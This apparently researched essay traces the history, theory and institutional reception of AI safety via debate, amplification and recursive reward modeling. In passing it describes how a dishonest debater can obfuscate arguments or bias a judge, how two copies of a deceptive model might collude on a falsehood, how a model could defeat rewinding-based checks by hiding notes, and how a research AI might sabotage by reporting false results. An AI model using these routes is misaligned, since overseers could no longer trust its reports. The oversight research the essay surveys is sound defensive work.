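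The paper illustrates this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob points to the second half. She splits her three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob points to 9–12. She then claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob points to 9–10, and Alice has to call either 9 or 10 a prime. The judge does a few additions and checks one number. Each round halves the range, so exposing a lie about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

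The debaters have to do much more computation than the judge. Bob has to know the right count in each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits. They described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

The mathematics in "AI safety via debate" (2018) was also already known to complexity theorists. Its proof about PSPACE relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook, and later papers trace its model, in which two all-powerful opponents argue before an efficient judge, to work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in 1981. The new idea was that a person might serve as the judge and that training might produce the two players.

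### When the right answer loses

Eighteen months after the debate paper appeared, theoretical work on debate had hardly begun. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model to find out when the most convincing answer is also the correct one. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of facts, and each turn reveals one of them. The judge updates her beliefs by the rules of probability but considers only N facts from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

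When each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on at most N, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With N + 1 relevant facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a tunnel's safety certificate is valid only if the tunnel passed all ten inspections. It did, but the judge starts by giving each inspection a 50% chance of having been passed. With five turns each, the honest debater can reveal five passes, while the opponent talks about irrelevant facts. The judge still sees only a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, that the tunnel passed the other five, so the debater who called the certificate invalid wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. On some other questions, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion until the end. On others, a dishonest debater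 uses up the time by raising unlikely problems that the honest one has to explain away.

They also derived a warning sign. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. An experimenter can measure this without knowing the right answer, so it is useful for the questions that debate is meant for.

In the model, debaters can't lie about individual facts, and the judge doesn't suspect them of choosing facts to suit their side. Debaters also can't make broad claims that they must then stay consistent with, such as that a brown patch is a dog's ear. Irving and colleagues had relied on such claims to keep debates short, and Kovařík and Carey agree that the claims seem critical to success. The model is therefore a better guide to how selective evidence can mislead than to how a full debate would go.

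In November 2026, the game theory paper *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* noted that the 2018 debate paper calls the game zero-sum but neither formalises nor analyses it.

### The cost of being honest

The main objection of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, was that the original theorem allowed the honest debater to simulate a computation for exponentially many steps. A debater who could win only by doing that much work would lose in practice. The theorem also covered only deterministic computations. Irving and colleagues had themselves pointed out that if each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together almost impossible.

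In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in T steps. The other, Bob, names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the debate were about a long legal contract, the judge would read only the disputed passage. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is.

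The theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Complexity theorists had long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their main theorems fail when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle. The debate theorem relativizes, meaning that it holds with any oracle, which gives a mathematical reason for having a second prover to argue against the first.

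People do not all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allowed for an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

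The theorem for random answers assumes that small errors do not build up. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments then depends on K, not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. The published protocol uses 192 × d² × log 100 samples to settle a dispute, where d is 150K. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million judgments. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

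Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in the proof assistant Lean, mainly to learn Lean. The proof cannot show that AI systems predict human judgments well enough to play their part, which has to be tested by experiment. It also covers only arguments that Alice can write out in full and that people could check with enough patience. The 2018 theorem was broader, since its debaters could explore trees of argument too large for anyone to write down.

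### Flaws that neither side can find

Debates that explore such trees run into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 92.9, so she splits her claim into four smaller ones: that it has no factor from 2 to 25, from 26 to 50, from 51 to 75, or from 76 to 92. The last claim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97, and Bob can find this out by trying the numbers. If Alice instead chooses a 600-digit product of two large primes, both debaters can still quickly determine that it is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Bob has to challenge one of her ranges and will probably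 pick one for which her claim is true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed Bob's need to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. She earns a reward if she is right about the direction, and human judgment decides the last round.

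Bob doesn't know which of four ranges contains the factor, so he gives each a 75% chance of not containing it. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's figure is wrong by 25 points. If she splits that range into four and neither of them can tell the parts apart, he is wrong by at most 6.25 points. Her possible reward shrinks because she knows no more than he does about where the factor is.

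According to the main theorem, for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without needing much more computing power than she has. How much more he may need depends heavily on the number of parts, q, because the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about 4,000 for four parts and a billion for ten. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something equally good.

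An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. A conclusion supported by a large majority of studies is stable, but a proof that depends on all 1,000 of its steps is not, because its ρ is 1,000. Alice can therefore lose with a correct but delicate argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish good delicate arguments from bad ones. For mathematical claims, they suggest machine-checked proofs.

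The main theorem in the first version of their paper contained a mistake: it defined stability with conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the probability of each part taken by itself. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors. Their correction is stronger evidence of close reading than a citation would be.

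### A simpler protocol and its limit

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a protocol that drops the probability estimates. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits her claim into parts. Bob either shows that her argument depends too much on individual parts, in which case she loses, or chooses a part to debate further.

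Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and concludes that most do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. He then objects that her argument is too sensitive to individual mistakes.

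The one-in-four chance corresponds to ρ = 4. If each part splits again in the same way, for three levels in all, a single debate has at least a 1/4³ (1 in 64) chance of exposing a lie. Running 300 debates, each ending in one human judgment, raises the chance to over 99%. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, nearly a million.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the prover-estimator protocol's in two ways. It holds for each question, not just on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier theorem Alice committed to a strategy before Bob chose his. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

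The protocol is called instance-optimal because there is a matching lower bound. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flawed part. Improving on this therefore requires assuming something about how people judge. Experiments would have to establish what can be assumed, and how often real arguments split into parts with a low ρ. The experiments at New York University and DeepMind can't settle this because they did not measure sensitivity.

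### Verification without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, MIT researchers Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether debate should have two sides. They object that developers may not have two models that are equally able and properly motivated, with one of them telling the truth, and they worry most about the last condition.

Irving and colleagues argued that the debaters could be equally able because the same network can play both sides, and they hoped that training would make honesty the winning strategy. The theorems show that an honest debater can win, but this offers little assurance if neither debater is honest, since two copies of a deceptive model might agree on a falsehood.

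Verifying a computation with one prover, instead of two opposing ones, is hard when the computation consults an oracle. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that a result on interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it still holds when computations can consult an oracle. The same year, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every such computation. If the result of a computation depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for special cases where a single prover is enough, in a paper published at ICML in 2026.

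In the first case the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers does not change the result. Suppose an assessment uses 10,000 human judgments and would come out the same if any 100 of them changed. If the AI system reports the wrong result, more than 100 of the judgments it reports must be false. A person who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. The system also has to show that it combined the judgments correctly, which the MIT group handled by adapting existing methods for checking computations.

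In the second case the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, whose algebraic structure makes a single query enough. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind. Chen and colleagues consider the result a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

Robustness is the more plausible assumption. The argument for it is that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every single judgment would not mean much, and that developers can add robustness by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for careless errors but not for a bias that all the people share. The method also needs the whole computation written out in advance as a circuit, a fixed diagram of elementary operations, whereas a debate can begin with a claim in ordinary language and break it into smaller claims along the way. The theorems do not address whether anyone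 can turn a task like reviewing a contract into a robust circuit in practice.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made single-prover checking more efficient by using the developer's control over the machine that runs the model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the developer does not rewind.

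Guan and colleagues tested the method on robust circuits, using a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The largest circuit queried the classifier about 67 million times, while the verifier typically needed 76 queries. For circuits that made fewer than about seven million queries, running the circuit was faster than using the method. The method uses no cryptography, which the researchers see as an advantage now that AI-discovered results have put cryptography's unproven assumptions under scrutiny.

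Theorists have also adopted debate as a standard case for studying other questions. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a verifier can check an AI system's work without learning the confidential data behind it. For example, a company might want evidence that a secret drug molecule passes laboratory tests, but whoever orders the tests has to hand over the molecule. They prove that no method can protect the secret for every computation with an oracle, and that adding a second debater does not help. Protection becomes possible if the laboratory cryptographically signs each test result. This requires trusting the laboratory, but it does not require an honest opponent or a robust computation.

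### What a correct verdict leaves open

Nearly all of these theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines how a debater can win while also influencing the judge on some other matter. When several true arguments support the same verdict, the debater can choose among them for that purpose.

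The example uses the protocol for random answers from the doubly-efficient debate paper. The judge rules against Alice, one of the debaters, only if her estimate is wrong by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 when K = 1. She can therefore shift every estimate by less than that without being caught. Each shifted estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A further check for errors that persist over several rounds limits how much she can shift her estimates but does not remove the problem.

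Systematic human error is a larger gap. The theorists' models cover judges who never err, who answer at random, or who err on a few questions that do not affect the result. None describes a judge with a firm false belief, like the people in the experiments on supersonic aircraft. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors among the open problems in the prover-estimator paper. The paper also refers to a 2025 sketch of a safety case that would combine theorems about debate with experiments.

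Training is another gap, since the theorems describe ideal play, not what a learning algorithm finds. In a 2023 paper, Xinyi Chen and others addressed part of this problem by designing learning algorithms for debate-like games with exponentially many strategies. Some theorists do follow the experiments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites both New York University studies in which arguments failed to help judges.

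### Newcomers and insiders

| Paper | Employers | Links to the 2018 authors, laboratories or safety funders |
|---|---|---|
| Kovařík and Carey, 2019 | University of Oxford, Czech Technical University | Oxford institute concerned with risks from AI; Czech state funding |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Google DeepMind | Irving is an author |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Berkeley, Texas | Irving is an author; one safety grant and one from a US science institute |
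| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | MIT | Funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project |
| *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, September 2026 | CSIRO | Australian government funding for alignment research |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Texas, Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Brown-Cohen is an author |
| Guan and colleagues, October 2026 | MIT, Technion, two other organisations | Two authors of *How to Avoid Debate* |
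| Chiesa and colleagues, October 2026 | EPFL in Lausanne, MIT | No laboratory among the employers |

The earliest paper had two authors, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though Vojtěch Kovařík also belonged to the Czech Technical University. Irving and colleagues acknowledge many useful discussions at a retreat the institute ran in January 2018. The next step came from DeepMind.

University theorists began working on debate in large numbers only in 2026, and several were already prominent in the mathematics it uses. Doubly-efficient debate is named after and modeled on doubly-efficient interactive proofs, which Yael Tauman Kalai introduced with Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum. Kalai is now an author of two of the papers on debate without an opponent. Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had co-written the 2025 impossibility result that the MIT group had to work around.

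In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how many bits of a debate and its question a judge has to read. Two of the six researchers were from universities, Mario Szegedy from Rutgers and Ilan Newman from Haifa, and the other four were from DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Szegedy had helped prove a famous theorem on checking proofs by reading only a few bits. For any question that a circuit of s elementary operations can answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it has the same practical weakness as the 2018 theorem.

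Complexity theorists have a reason to study debate even if they have no interest in AI safety. A proof that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits to settle a suitable question about n bits would imply that no circuit with fewer than 8n operations can answer that question. The best bound known for an explicit problem is about 5n, and improving such bounds is one of the field's central problems.

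Twelve people with university affiliations who had not written the earlier debate papers contributed to this work in 2026, counting Szegedy and Newman. AI safety funding supported some of them. A grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported Jiawei Li, while a US National Science Foundation institute supported Zhiyang Xun. The MIT group used funding from a government programme for alignment research to argue that debate may be unnecessary.

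## Use inside the laboratories and the safety community

Researchers took the ideas in the 2018 papers with them when they changed jobs. Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in early 2021. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and by June 2026 had co-founded a research organisation called Resolution. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic. They and their colleagues already cared about the problem and could use the best language models of the day, so they faced few of the obstacles a university group would have. If even they made slow progress with the proposals, slow uptake at universities is weaker evidence that academics were indifferent.

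### Summaries and critiques at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety researchers began with thought experiments and toy mathematical models. Irving told Filan in 2022 that he, Christiano and Amodei turned to language models because they wanted to test schemes in which people and machines discuss a problem. Their early work used summarization, since a judge should be able to check a summary against the article alone. Irving later found that the judge sometimes needs other sources, because the best summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined or convert a price into another currency.

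*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to whole novels. A program cuts the book into passages short enough for a version of GPT-3 to process, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins groups of summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again, until one summary covers the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. Someone judging a summary of other summaries reads only those summaries, not the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgment would cost more than 50 times as much if the person had to read the book first.

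Wu and his six colleagues all worked at OpenAI, on a team managed by two of them, Leike and Christiano. They call their approach "directly inspired" by the amplification and reward modeling papers, and describe it as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. The program cuts the text by length, so it doesn't have to learn how a person would split each question, which was a hard part of the 2018 proposal. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many natural tasks can be split into useful parts.

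About 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human-written one. Many of the other summaries left out important details or missed the wider context, probably in part because the books were split into passages. If a remark in chapter 2 looks trivial, the model may drop it from that passage's summary, and the higher-level summaries can't restore it even if the ending depends on it. The model did see earlier summaries alongside each passage, which helps it understand a late chapter but not predict what will matter later.

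OpenAI then trained models to criticise answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws, both minor and serious, and rated the answers lower. They took about as long as people without help and edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. However, the critic had learned from the same group of people it was helping, and the paper describes the effect as getting them to be more careful. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that a critic can find flaws those people could never have found themselves.

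Writing critiques is a small step towards two of the 2018 proposals, recursive reward modeling and debate. A critic is the kind of assistant that recursive reward modeling calls for. Irving suggested a similar first step for debate when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute in March 2019: a second model could point to the word or phrase in an answer that most needed checking. Leike later said that writing critiques was roughly the most that language models had been able to do for these proposals.

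### Debate at DeepMind and Anthropic

At DeepMind, Irving worked on components that debate would need. A debate ends when the judge reaches a statement she can check for herself, and Irving told Filan that the facts everyone knows are too few to settle interesting questions. His team therefore trained GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from sources it looks up. In the example of the transit line, a debater could then quote a geological survey as well as the report in front of the engineer. Irving also included in this programme a project in which one language model tries to trick another into bad behaviour.

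By then he defined debate more loosely. He told Filan that in the most general sense it was "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". He was confident that developers would use such models, but less sure about the rules around them. Much later work counts as debate under this definition, including work by people who had never heard of the 2018 paper, so the definition is too broad to use for measuring the paper's influence.

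The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* credits Anthropic's work on debate to the original 2018 proposal and a newer agenda developed with New York University. The newer agenda differs from the 2018 design in several ways. Researchers train the judge extensively on questions with known answers. The judge considers the whole argument instead of following it down to a single disputed point, and may leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Allowing undecided debates is meant to help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find.

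Anthropic's earlier attempts at debate had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. In the 2023 experiments, each debater therefore wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's, and tried to anticipate the likely objections. During training, a debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other.

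The judge, a model that could not read the story, improved from 73.1% to 77.7% accuracy over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement came from training the judge. Stronger debaters alone made no clear difference, a less encouraging result than Bowman's account of Anthropic's debate training that year. The paper's acknowledgments name Irving, Leike, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all helped write the 2018 papers or the 2019 appeal to social scientists.

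### From superalignment to a safety case

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike named debate, recursive reward modeling and amplification as typical methods of scalable oversight. He expected RLHF alone to fail because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing.

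Leike particularly wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little work on alignment. Such people might have found the 2018 papers a useful introduction, but they would have read them after being recruited. The 2018 proposals did not dominate the team's work. Later that year, Leike and others at OpenAI released the paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which is mostly about a different question. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

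Irving had left DeepMind for the UK institute by then. He told TIME in 2024 that laboratories could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they wanted to. The institute's alignment team studied debate first. UK AISI's *Debate Sequence*, a series of posts on LessWrong, describes a plan to train honest systems with scalable oversight, using theory about how training converges and experiments on what it produces.

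The most developed product of this plan is a 2025 sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate to be honest and continues training it while it is in use. The argument then depends on four claims:

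1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The fourth claim is necessary because the second is only that the system is mostly honest. Suppose the system misreports ten of 1,000 experiments. A company that bases each decision on dozens of results may come to no harm, but one that would release a dangerous model because of a single false result needs a stronger guarantee. The first claim is also harder to establish than it seems, because a system might play well on the arguments that came up in training but have a better dishonest strategy that it never discovered there. Buhl and colleagues therefore require guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

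Nobody can yet make this case for a real system, and Buhl and colleagues present it as a way to identify the research still needed. Irving gave a reason to doubt the first claim in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that models could keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy fell, whereas people can argue for hours. On the second claim, he said that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

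The institute had tried to build a field of outside researchers, and its grants paid for some of the university theory of 2026. Resolution, where Irving is now chief scientist, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to his LessWrong page, and will rely more on AI. It still plans to employ researchers on subjects including scalable oversight and complexity theory, but Irving expects AI systems to do much of the theoretical work because a computer can check a proof. If the plan works, he will have less need of the academic readers he was trying to reach in 2018.

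### Reception on the forums and in courses

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement of the debate paper, two members had posted commentaries on it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for more technical discussion. One worked through the paper section by section. He had been thinking about a similar scheme before the paper came out and doubted that debate would work, mainly because a debater who discovers a better answer halfway through can't switch to it without losing. He liked the precise definition of the game but skipped the experiments as mostly irrelevant to his interests. By the end he was less sure of debate and, to his own surprise, a little more confident in amplification.

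In the main discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai praised the complexity analogies and the long list of worries, and added another worry. Suppose Alice supports her answer with twenty weak points. Her confidence in them is right on average, but with limited time to think, she will be too confident about some. Bob can study ten of the points for twice as long and attack the one where she is most overconfident. The format would then penalise answers that depend on many modest pieces of evidence, even if Alice is honest. Years later, theorists worked on the related problem of how much a conclusion depends on any one of its parts.

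The thread also revealed a disagreement between the authors that was not visible in the paper. Dai asked what would happen if a debater found a psychological weakness in the judge and exploited it before the opponent could warn her. Christiano replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense" against this. He called the wording of the paper's relevant section a compromise, though not far from his own view. Irving had no LessWrong account at the time, so someone else posted his answers.

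The link post for the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues, which went up in January 2019, has no comments, while the thread on reward modeling has twelve. The link was one entry in a long series of Christiano's own posts on amplification, and forum readers had plenty of other places to argue about the idea. The lack of comments therefore doesn't show that they had no interest in amplification, but it does suggest that the paper contained little they considered new.

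A later reader found the series through a forum guide to getting started in alignment research. Many of the posts dated from 2018, so the reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing amplification. Christiano answered that it was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that he now saw its limits more clearly. The tree of subquestions could be arbitrarily large compared with what the person could do alone, but the models' ability seemed to limit its size. He had moved on to a related method and was turning to the hardest cases for such methods.

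Leike was less troubled by such limits. While still at OpenAI, he wrote in a forum comment that he had never seen a good reason to think any of the three proposals would scale indefinitely. He thought they only had to work long enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, so he didn't understand why so many people had lost confidence over obfuscated arguments. In his view, Christiano wanted to rely on controlling each step of a system's reasoning, whereas Leike preferred to have other systems find faults in the result.

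There is less evidence about teaching. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French safety organisation, draws on a 2024 text by Bowman to explain what debate is good for. The University of Utah's computer science website has a copy of the paper by Leike and colleagues in a folder of readings. Someone there may have taught it, but the file doesn't show that any student read it. The newcomer who asked about amplification had learned of it from forum posts, not from the October paper.

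### Why insiders think uptake was slow

In the same comment, Leike guessed at the reasons for the apparent lack of progress. His best guess was that few people wanted to run more toy tasks or more experiments with only humans, and that language models had not been good enough for much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4. He added that most people then working on these methods seldom posted on the forums.

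He was answering someone who wondered why they had heard so little about the proposals. His explanation therefore concerns why the forums were quiet and what work was happening at the laboratories, and it may not apply to universities. It is also convenient for him, because if the models were too weak, the proposals could still be right, and their inventors need not ask whether they had chosen the wrong problem or explained it badly.

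Better evidence than Irving's recollection supports his account of the models, though. In 2019, before anyone had to explain a lack of progress, he told the Future of Life Institute that every machine learning experiment on debate so far had used images because images were easier. He hoped to start with shallow debates in language. In a later attempt that failed, Anthropic's researchers ran into the weakness he had expected and reported it as a practical problem in their experiments.

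The other half of Leike's explanation is less well supported. The group at New York University ran long debates between people, and so did Beth Barnes at OpenAI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving described how Barnes had people argue about physics problems and fixed each flaw in the rules as it appeared, until she got stuck on obfuscated arguments. Experiments with humans alone could therefore produce important results. If few people wanted to do them, it was probably because of the cost and the lack of professional reward, not because there was nothing left to learn.

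Leike had given a different explanation in December 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. He said the machine learning and safety communities had historically been somewhat separate, and he partly blamed his fellow safety researchers for writing too many vague blog posts, which others found hard to criticise or build on. He urged them to learn the vocabulary of machine learning and write papers that NeurIPS could publish, because people were much more likely to engage with that format. He gave this advice a year after posting an academic-style paper himself, so he evidently didn't think the gap had closed.

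He also wanted benchmarks for safety. Anyone could download ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and test an image classifier on it within half an hour. A researcher who improved the score could publish the result and perhaps had a better chance of getting a job. A well-made safety benchmark could attract people in the same way. None of the three 2018 papers had supplied one. The later popularity of weak-to-strong generalization, which came with a score to improve, fits the idea that benchmarks attract researchers.

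Leike expected one part of his programme, reward modeling, to spread on its own. He thought that people who wanted to use reinforcement learning in the real world, especially in robotics, were finding that they needed reward models. Reward models did spread through RLHF, though more in language models than in robotics. Recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification did not yet have this kind of demand from people with a practical problem.

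Irving later told 80,000 Hours that the laboratories do hardly any theory, because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. Google DeepMind's papers on the theory of debate, several of which he co-wrote, are an exception. He also recalled disagreeing with Amodei at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable, while Irving expected this to break down once systems passed human level. Amodei might describe the argument differently, but if Irving remembers it correctly, two of the debate paper's co-authors disagreed almost from the start about a question that affects how urgently anyone needs methods like theirs.

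All of this testimony comes from people who invented the proposals or worked on them for years. They can explain their own decisions, but they can only guess why professors elsewhere who read the abstracts did not pursue the work.

### What other researchers knew

Nobody seems to have interviewed or surveyed university researchers about why they took up or ignored the three papers. The closest evidence is 97 interviews that Vael Gates conducted in February and March 2022, almost all with researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates did not choose the interviewees for an interest in safety, though some presumably worked at companies. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% of AI alignment.

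Gates recorded answers from 55 of them on whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Of those who were not interested, some had other priorities, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

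Leike and colleagues had tried to meet these needs in 2018 with a list of challenges and instructions for getting started, and Evans and colleagues had outlined three projects in 2019. The people Gates interviewed either had not seen this material or were not persuaded by it. The interviews don't show which, but the requests for something specific suggest that many had never seen it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity with particular terms. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. The figures are the percentages of respondents who had never heard of a term or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

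| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

More than three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many academics therefore seem to have sympathised with the aim of the 2018 papers without knowing the name of the papers' field. Respondents were even less familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation.

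The sample included so few academics that the 63% could be off by more than ten points in either direction. People who answer a survey about AI safety probably know more about it than those who don't, so the true figure may well be higher. But a researcher could know the debate paper well without knowing the term "scalable oversight", which appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but not in the title of any of the three 2018 papers.

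In a small test relevant to Leike's advice about format, Gates and a colleague showed 28 machine learning researchers several short introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical or speculative arguments, which supports Leike's advice about vocabulary. But their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, so academics were evidently willing to read a blog if they liked the author and the style. The series also says little about catastrophic risk, as several forum members pointed out, which may be partly why it did well. The test did not include a conference paper, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

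### Papers or blog posts

If the 2018 papers mainly served insiders, insiders should have used them in ways they could not have used the earlier blog posts. Whether they did varies by proposal.

There is little sign of this for amplification. Christiano had been publishing posts about the idea before October 2018, and he helped to manage the book project that applied it. Wu and colleagues cite the paper, but researchers usually cite a paper on a method when one exists, and Christiano, one of Wu's co-authors, already knew the method because he had helped to invent it. In the discussion under Vika's post, he wrote that training methods would quite likely take this form even if nobody read his work, and pointed out that others had published AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration at about the same time.

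The paper helped at least one insider, Leike, who counted it among the clearest explanations of Christiano's thinking. He compares the two approaches in several places in his own paper. But he had also consulted Christiano directly, which a university reader could not easily have done.

Recursive reward modeling depended even less on publication. In the same thread, Wei Dai asked what was new in the DeepMind paper, since an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Christiano replied that, as he understood it, DeepMind had reached the idea mostly independently. Leike led a team that was already building reward models, and he took the plan with him to OpenAI. He would probably have done the same work if his paper had been a blog post, though people outside his team might have found it harder to cite.

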